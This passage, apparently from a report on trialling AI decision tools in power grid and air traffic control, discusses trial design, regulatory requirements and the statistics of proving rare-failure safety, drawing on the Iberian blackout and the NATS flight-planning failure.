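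Longer periods reduce this problem. The team could switch once a week and leave out the first day after each switch. But neighbouring days tend to be alike, even after matching. With a correlation of 0.2 between days in the same week, the six remaining days give about as much information as three independent ones. Each arm then needs about 41 weeks instead of 120 days, and the whole trial takes over a year and a half.

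A one-day gap between weeks with and without the tool is long enough to prevent carry-over effects in batteries, but not in operators. An operator may learn a good switching plan from the tool and reuse that plan the following week without it, which makes the measured gain too small. If she instead gets out of practice, she performs worse in the weeks without the tool, and the measured gain is too large. Having some control desks work without the tool throughout the trial would help detect both effects.

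The team should choose the weeks at random and keep the schedule from traders, who might otherwise change their prices when the tool is in use. It should also count each day in the arm it was assigned to. Suppose the 120 days assigned to the tool cost an average of £7.76 million each, which is the expected 3% saving. Engineers switched the tool off on the ten hardest days, which cost £14 million each. Excluding those ten days would lower the average to £7.19 million and raise the apparent saving to 10%.

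### Limited authority with a fallback

In the trials described so far, a person approves every action. A team testing autonomous control can give the tool authority over a small part of the service, as Swissgrid did with its energy purchases. The tool might control up to 50 MW in one region, with engineers ready to switch back to the old method.

The limit caps the cost of an ordinary mistake. If the tool picks a plant that is £100 per MWh too expensive and an engineer notices after half an hour, the loss is £2,500. The limit should also depend on the fallback. If engineers can restore only 200 MW within five minutes, the tool should not be able to remove more than that in the same time.

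A fallback that nobody uses during the trial remains untested. The team could test it by switching the tool off twice a week at unannounced times, which would provide about 26 tests in three months. Each test should measure how long operators take to understand the situation as well as how long they take to switch to the fallback. The time they take to understand the situation is likely to matter more in air traffic control, because a controller can't safely take over a dozen aircraft until she knows what each one is doing.

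Limiting the tool's authority makes its benefit hard to measure. If the tool saves £30 on each of the 1,200 MWh it can control in a day, it saves £36,000, or less than 0.5% of the £8 million bill. Even with matching that removes 95% of the variance, detecting that saving in the total bill would take more than 5,000 days in each arm. The team would instead have to value each action separately, which again requires estimating what the engineers would have done.

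Operators also tend to allow automatic control first on quiet nights, when a mistake would do least harm. This is sensible, but the results are weak evidence about busy days. A small trial mainly shows that the tool, its data and its fallback work together in the real service, and it can't prove that a serious failure is very unlikely.

### What operators and regulators would require

Before giving an AI tool authority to act in live operations, a grid or air traffic operator would probably want a fixed version of the tool, a written limit on what it can do, and a tested way to turn it off. The operator would also need trained staff on every shift, a record of each decision, and a rule for when to stop the trial. Regulators are still working out how much more to require.

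On 10 November 2025, EASA published for comment a proposal for detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. The specifications form a general framework that isn't yet part of the rules for any one activity. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal in 2026 would apply the framework to each area of aviation. EASA's summary of its AI work for a conference in September 2026 lists the first proposal but not the second.

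The third issue of EASA's concept paper, which contains the guidance on level 3 and adds guidance on reinforcement learning, is also still a draft. EASA describes it as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. Keane and colleagues place Bluebird's agents between levels 2 and 3, so a live trial of their full abilities would depend partly on draft guidance.

EASA expects tests to cover normal, abnormal and extreme conditions, and expects the operator to have a way to detect declining performance, changes in the data and cyberattacks after the tool enters service. The amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how much people rely on the tool. For AI tools that aviation organisations use, EASA suggests that formal qualification may be unnecessary if the output is fully and independently verified. A separate conventional program that checked every clearance might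 meet that condition, but a quick look from a busy controller would hardly count as full verification.

Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which regulates air traffic control, has issued draft guidance on AI. In January 2026 Keane and colleagues still described its guidance as developing, and they expect it to resemble EASA's. The CAA already recommends assurance cases, which are structured arguments that link a main claim to evidence. For a limited trial, the main claim might be that the tool can't put a flight at unacceptable risk. Supporting claims would cover the tool's limits, the controller's ability to take over and the quality of the data, each with test results and stated assumptions. British law on autonomous flight is also under review, and the Law Commission is examining who would be liable for an accident.

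The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of electricity. A tool that keeps power lines within their limits may well qualify, while one that only chooses the cheapest of several safe offers may not. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout a system's life, document how it works, keep logs, allow effective human oversight and ensure suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

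These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the category that includes electricity supply and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. Aviation is a special case because the Act's requirements reach it through EASA's rules. A Dutch grid trial this winter would not yet have to meet the high-risk duties, and a trial confined to Britain would normally fall outside the Act altogether.

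The Act also regulates tests of high-risk systems in real conditions before they are fully approved. In the version adopted in 2024, a national authority has to approve the plan, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's recommendations. A test can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. The eight-month trial in the invented example would need the extension, and the trial with weekly switching would be too long even with it.

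*Operating Personnel Credentials*, a standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), requires certified operators in the real-time positions that control the main grid. The earlier version, from 2011, allowed uncertified staff to do this work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator, who kept "ultimate responsibility". Such a rule lets certified operators use a tool's advice, and it doesn't prohibit automatic control, since software has long adjusted generators every few seconds while certified operators are on duty. But a trial that put an AI agent in charge and left the position empty would be very hard to reconcile with the standard.

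For the American power industry, EPRI's *SAFERai.power* describes a planned "AI System Risk File" for each important use of AI. The file would include the tool's purpose, limits, data sources, degree of autonomy, test results and record of incidents, along with the events that should trigger a new assessment. A software update would be an obvious trigger. An update halfway through an alternating trial could also mean that the team had tested two different tools.

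EPRI separates evidence about the product from evidence about its use at a particular company. For example, a developer might show that a tool gives good advice, while a utility lets it operate equipment that the developer never tested. EPRI therefore plans stronger safeguards for tools that can change settings than for tools that only read data.

The file has no legal force, and EPRI is still developing it. EPRI plans to spend six months on the basic design and then run pilots, with the full set of free software due in 2028. More than 25 organisations have joined as founding members, including NERC and the grid operators PJM and MISO, according to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*. With their support, the file could become common practice without a new law.

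### Whether the requirements block useful trials

Many developers worry that regulators won't allow a tool into real operations without evidence from real operations. Marc Thomas of NATS told Karp and Iannotta that Project Bluebird wanted to encourage regulation for higher levels of automation, because "otherwise, is that going to happen?" The Turing Institute expected an autonomous controller to take a very long time to regulate and bring into service, so the project planned to turn to more realistic uses after its live shadow trials.

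If a tool really could save £240,000 a day, each year of delay would cost about £88 million. The tool may also be out of date by the time it is approved, and replacing it with a newer model could mean repeating much of the approval work. Small companies are likely to find this harder than large suppliers. Europe adds to the wait by writing general standards first, whereas the FAA has chosen to learn from individual applications and standardise later.

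The opposing view is that meeting these requirements is the real test. Existing operations already have trained staff, backup procedures and someone who answers for mistakes, so a tool that saves 3% only when it doesn't have to include them has not yet beaten the existing operation. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues that calling a system AI is no reason to accept less control or understanding of it. Meeting the requirements is also informative, because a team that has to demonstrate its fallback will learn how long a handover takes, and one that has to state the tool's limits may find that it doesn't know them.

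The second view is more convincing for requirements that test something the service will depend on, such as limits, logs, handovers and staffing. A trial should include these requirements from the start, and their cost should count against the tool's savings. The complaint about circularity is fair when a regulator demands the evidence for full deployment before allowing even a small, reversible trial.

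Rules have not been much of a barrier to decision support so far. TenneT, Deutsche Bahn and the FAA have all given advisory tools to working staff, and Swissgrid went on to automate purchases. These operators mainly lack a published comparison, which no regulator prevented them from making. They could collect much of the evidence for one by randomizing schedules and keeping better records.

The barrier is much higher for autonomous air traffic control. According to Bailey, EASA's first proposal encourages controlled experiments with AI in lower-risk areas, but keeping aircraft apart carries higher risk. Regulators could state in advance which simulator and shadow-trial results would justify a small live trial, for example in one quiet sector at night with a controller at the desk. Developers would then know what to aim for, and regulators would find it harder to relax the standard after seeing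 a promising result.

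## Why rare failures escape measurement

A small live trial in one quiet sector would almost certainly contain no collisions, with or without the AI tool, so their absence would be weak evidence that the tool is safe.

### The rule of three

Suppose a tool has the same unknown probability p of failing on every evening, and each evening is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through n evenings without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

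(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a team whose tool has run for 300 evenings without a failure can claim with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1% of evenings. To claim fewer than 0.1%, the team would need 3,000 evenings without a failure, which would take more than eight years.

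Air traffic control needs much lower failure rates. To support a claim that a tool fails less than once in ten million flight hours, a trial needs 30 million flight hours without a failure. A sector with an average of ten aircraft for 16 hours a day handles 160 flight hours daily, so the trial would last 187,500 days, or 513 years. If one failure occurred, the 3 in the formula would become 4.7 and the trial would take over 800 years.

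Using the tool everywhere would be quicker. If it handled 8,000 aircraft every day, the number NATS handles on its busiest days, for an hour each, it would reach 30 million hours in about ten years. But it would control the whole country's traffic for that decade before anyone had the evidence.

It also takes a long time to show that a tool is better than the existing operation. If the old failure rate is known, showing that a tool has halved it requires a period long enough to expect about 20 failures at the old rate. At that rate, 12 or fewer failures would occur by chance in only 3.9% of such periods, so a count that low is significant at the usual 5% level. A tool that had halved the rate would average 10 failures and have 12 or fewer about 79% of the time, close to the 80% power that studies usually aim for.

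| Event | Assumed old rate | Time needed to show a halving |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the N-1 rule | 20 per 1,000 hours | 6 weeks |
| Loss of separation | 10 a year | 2 years |
| Blackout of a whole region | 1 in 20 years | 400 years |

Even the old blackout rate is a guess based on a handful of events. A team that had to measure both rates during the trial would need to run each method for nearly twice as long as the table shows.

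### The limits of testing

Two papers from 1993 used this arithmetic to make a general argument about software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails about once in ten billion hours, so testing one copy until it failed would take an average of 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

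Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts, one of which is to repair each fault that testing reveals and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experimental program, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the requirement, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

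A team can also run three separately written versions and let them vote. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. If two actually fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would still have a 92% chance of revealing no joint failure, and the team would believe the system was over 300 times more reliable than it was. Measuring the joint failures directly would take as long as testing the whole system.

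Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that a computer can test much faster than real time. If a system makes one decision a day and each decision takes a tenth of a second to test, testing against the same ten-hour requirement would take about 1.3 years of computing. A day-ahead switching planner makes decisions at that pace, but its calculations usually take much longer than a tenth of a second. Testers also need a reliable way to tell whether each plan was right.

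Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what someone should believe after t hours without a failure. With no other evidence about the software, their formula gives:

chance of no failure in the next s hours = t / (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one. The chance is as high as 95% only for the next 53 hours. Someone who wanted an even chance of a million failure-free hours, but could test for only 1,000, would essentially have to believe before testing that the system was that reliable.

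A good record with earlier products gives only limited assurance about the next one. Littlewood and Strigini give the chance of another success after n successes in n attempts as (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company whose last eight systems all met their targets would therefore have a 90% chance of success with the ninth, provided it was the same kind of system.

### Adding evidence from before the test

These arguments are about testing alone, but engineers usually know more about a system than its test results. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their earlier paper and explained that the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it, rejecting the common reading that they had set one numerical limit for all software. If they rewrote the paper, they would put more emphasis on how confident anyone can be in a claim about reliability.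 They also see advantages in recognising evidence for the probability of perfection, which is the chance that a program has no relevant fault. Careful design and proofs are evidence of perfection, but they are little help in estimating whether a faulty program fails once in a thousand hours or once in a million.

Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a tool has no dangerous fault, but don't know how often such a fault would cause failures. The tool then runs for 1,000 hours without failing. A fault that causes frequent failures would probably have appeared already, while one that causes very rare failures will probably stay hidden. The risk of a failure in the next 1,000 hours is therefore highest if the fault causes failures at a rate between these extremes, about one in 1,400 hours. Even then, the risk is only 2.6%, compared with 50% without the engineers' prior evidence.

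In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, and the method finds the worst result consistent with them. Salako (2025) uses this method in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* to derive worst-case probabilities that software will operate without failure in the future.

The result depends on the 90% figure. A certificate could support that figure for a safeguarded tool, but a proof holds only relative to its model, so the remaining 10% must also cover errors in the model. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody records how often "proved" properties turn out to be false. Without that data, it is hard to say whether 90% is cautious or far too optimistic.

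The tests may also be less independent than they look. A thousand mild evenings in a row are much weaker evidence than a thousand evenings drawn from every season. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that assuming independence can be very optimistic. As tests without failures accumulate, a sufficiently sceptical assessor becomes more confident at first that the failure rate is within the permitted limit, but that confidence then falls towards zero. The assessor can explain an ever longer run without failures by supposing that the tests resemble one another and that the true failure rate is slightly above the limit.

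Testing can be enough for more modest reliability targets. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. By the rule of three, a backup controller that must work on 999 out of 1,000 occasions needs 3,000 successful tests, which a simulator could run in a weekend. Littlewood and Strigini give the target for the protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor as no more than one failure in a billion demands, which is much harder to justify.

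### The Iberian blackout

Existing operations can also have a long clean record before a disaster. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity in what ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls the most severe European blackout in over 20 years. It was also the first caused by excessive voltage. ENTSO-E's expert panel published its findings in March 2026, and its press briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), describes the sequence of events.

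Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators and coils called shunt reactors can absorb it, which lowers the voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage, and some conventional plants absorbed less than the rules required.

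Earlier that day, operators had damped oscillations on the grid with measures that also raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. Staff had to switch the shunt reactors by hand. They had disconnected some while the oscillations were pushing the voltage down, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected.

At 12:32:57, plants producing 355 MW disconnected in Granada. About 20 seconds later, another 1,655 MW disconnected in other provinces within roughly a second. These plants also stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected to avoid damage. By 12:33:21 Spain had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco. Automatic systems cut off customers to save the grid but could not stop a collapse driven by high voltage.

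More than 50 million people lost power in the Iberian blackout, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Restoring power took about 12 hours in Portugal and almost 16 in Spain (Meyer-Tien, *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*). Suppose that Spain lost 25,000 MW of demand and that power returned at a steady rate. Spanish customers would have gone without about 200,000 MWh, more than 450 times what the British transmission grid failed to deliver in the year to March 2025. In a hypothetical record of 20 ordinary years at 400 MWh each and one such day, that day would account for 96% of the lost energy, and a trial that ended the day before would not have measured it.

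Routine indicators gave almost no warning of the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025. It was a typical spring day, and voltages on the 400-kilovolt network stayed below the Spanish limit of 435 kilovolts before the incident (Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*). *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), which reproduces a chapter of the panel's report, notes that the earlier oscillations met none of the criteria on the common severity scale that European grid operators use to report incidents. Even the high voltage during the collapse did not count as a voltage violation in Spain, because it lasted 16 seconds and the scale requires more than 30.

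The raw measurements were more informative. Voltage became more variable from about 9:00, and soon after 10:30 it briefly came close to 435 kilovolts in part of the network. This left little margin, because the rules allowed generators to disconnect at 435 or 440. S&P Global also mentions media reports linking the blackout to an incident on 22 April, when Spain's rail operator and a refinery lost power. In hindsight these events look like warnings, but nobody has shown how often similar days passed without trouble. If an alarm based on such signs had sounded on 50 ordinary days for each dangerous one, operators might have found it hard to act on.

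### One flight plan in 15 million

The failure of NATS's flight-planning system on 28 August 2023 gave even less warning. The system reads airlines' flight plans and passes the British part of each route to controllers. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to one valid flight plan, for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

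The software looked for the point where the flight would leave British airspace. It rejected two candidates because they weren't in the airline's original plan, then tried Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The flight therefore appeared to leave Britain long before it entered. The software shut itself down, as designed, to keep bad data away from controllers. The backup ran the same software, received the same plan and also shut down. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds of the plan's arrival.

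Staff could enter about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, compared with the usual 700 to 800 at busy times. The review found no safety incidents directly caused by the failure, so the fallback kept people in the air safe but could not keep the service running. The failure affected more than 700,000 people and likely cost £75 million to £100 million in total. A tool that saved £2 million a year by reducing delays would need about 40 years to offset the cost of one such day.

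The system had already processed more than 15 million plans without this combination occurring, and its performance was "reported to be very good". By the rule of three, 15 million clean plans support a failure rate below one in five million. At 8,000 plans a day, a rate at that limit would still produce a failure about every 20 months, so the record was never strong evidence against a failure within the next few years.

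NATS had told the manufacturer in writing that the software must handle duplicate waypoint codes, but the programmers missed this part of the logic. That written requirement would have been a better warning than any performance indicator. NATS and the manufacturer say they could not reasonably have foreseen the exact circumstances. That is plausible for the exact flight, but testing the requirement needed only one suitable pair of waypoints with the same code, and over 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another. The review panel would have expected such testing, and recommended that NATS examine how it checks software.

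### Three ways a clean live record misleads

Operators catch some of a tool's mistakes, so the harm seen in a trial understates how often the tool gives dangerous advice. Suppose a tool gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 recommendations and operators catch 95% of it. Harm then occurs once in 200,000 recommendations, and a trial of 60,000 recommendations has a 74% chance of recording none. If it records none, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of harm at one in 20,000. If the company removed the operators, the true rate would be one in 10,000, twice that limit. The trial should therefore record every rejected recommendation and have experts judge what would have happened if an operator had accepted it.

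A tool's overall failure rate can also change as conditions change. Suppose it fails on one in 100,000 ordinary evenings and one in 1,000 evenings of extreme heat. If 1% of evenings are extremely hot, the overall rate is about two in 100,000. If that share rises to 5%, the overall rate triples, although the tool hasn't changed. A single average doesn't show how the rate depends on conditions. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the performance of machine-learning components, keeps separate failure rates for different situations. This works only if each situation occurs often enough to estimate its rate, and extreme heat may be too rare.

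Updates make rare failures even harder to measure, because the earlier record comes from a different version of the tool. If a developer updates an air traffic tool every three months, one sector gives each version about 14,600 flight hours. Even with no failures, that is only enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 4,900 hours. A bad correction can make a safe program dangerous, and Littlewood and Strigini put no upper limit on the harm it could do. This is a reason to discard the whole earlier record even after a small correction, though doing so seems too strict.

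*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much evidence from winter driving should count when a self-driving car moves to summer conditions. In its example, an assessor is 80% sure that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 in each season, and 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, her worst-case confidence that the summer rate is below one in 1,000 is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would.

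The old evidence is therefore useful, but it counts for only about an eighth of its actual amount, and each addition helps less than the last. The calculation also assumes that the software does not change, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave updates to future work. It would be harder to defend 90% confidence that a new version is no worse than the old one than 90% confidence that the system does no worse in better weather.

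A developer could instead freeze the tool and expand its use in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes this approach, called confidence bootstrapping. The tool starts with little exposure, and each period without failures justifies somewhat more. A control room could begin with one quiet sector and add others as failure-free hours accumulate. But the developer can't improve the tool in the meantime without weakening the evidence, which is a serious drawback when AI models change every few months.

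### Counting near misses

The most practical remedy is to count less serious, more common events, such as breaches of the N-1 rule or clearances that fail to ensure separation. These counts help predict disasters only if a stable share of such events leads to disaster and that share is the same with the tool as without it.

Suppose a control room has 200 near misses a year and one in 1,000 leads to a disaster, or one disaster every five years. A new tool halves the near misses to 100, so the team expects one disaster every ten years. But if the tool mainly prevents mild cases that engineers would have corrected anyway, perhaps one in 400 of the remaining near misses leads to a disaster. The true rate is then one every four years, so the service has become more dangerous even though near misses fell by half. Grading near misses by how close they came to disaster would help reveal the change.

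Near misses are most informative where failure comes from using up a physical margin, such as the distance between aircraft or the spare capacity of a line. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software often fails because of a particular combination of events, without a gradual build-up of stress. The NATS system had no near misses to count because it either processed a flight plan or stopped. The Spanish grid had a physical margin, but the reporting thresholds excluded short voltage excursions. A demonstration should therefore keep the raw measurements as well as the official incident counts.

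### Looking for failures in simulation

Developers can use a simulator to search for disasters instead of waiting for them to happen. A search program varies the weather, faults and demand, moving towards the conditions that bring the simulated grid closest to collapse. This can find a dangerous case within hours, and developers can then repair the tool. The search does not give a failure rate, because it deliberately picks unlikely cases. Finding nothing is weak evidence of safety unless the team knows how thoroughly the program searched.

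The search can also find only failures that the simulator can produce. In Spain, many protection settings differed from the requirements or did not suit the system's needs. A simulator built from the rules might have kept plants with those settings connected, and the simulated grid would have survived. Even afterwards, investigators had too few synchronised measurements to reconstruct the oscillations fully, according to Digital Substation. Faster computers have made very long simulated tests possible, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that the main doubt is then whether the test environment and the program that judges each result are correct.

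Importance sampling estimates how often a rare failure happens by making its causes common in a simulator, then reducing the weight of each result to compensate. If a grid collapses only when two particular lines fail on the same evening, and each fails independently on one evening in 1,000, the collapse rate is one evening in a million. With ordinary simulation, a team would need about 100 million simulated evenings to estimate that rate with a standard error of 10% of its value.

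Now suppose the simulator makes each line fail on half of all evenings. Both fail on a quarter of them, so 1,000 runs produce about 250 collapses. The simulator has made each line's failure 500 times too common, so each collapse counts as only 1/500 × 1/500, or four in a million. The estimate is:

250 × 0.000004 / 1,000 = 0.000001

This is the right answer, with a standard error of about 5%. About 300 runs would have been enough for 10%. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the same answer without a simulator, but the simulation method also works when the outcome depends on what an AI tool does after both lines fail.

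Importance sampling assumes that the team has the original probabilities right and has made every important cause more common. If the team overlooks that a single storm takes out both lines on one evening in 100,000, the true collapse rate is 11 times the estimate. The calculated error would still be about 5%, because it covers only the randomness of the simulation. More runs would reduce that error without correcting the estimate.

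Records of ordinary faults can test such an assumption. A grid with 300 similar pairs of lines and 20 years of records has about 2.2 million pair-evenings. If the lines in each pair failed independently, the records should contain about two joint failures. If storms also took out both lines at the assumed rate, the records should contain about 24. An engineer could tell the two cases apart without waiting for a blackout, although a cause that has never occurred would still be missing from both the records and the simulator.
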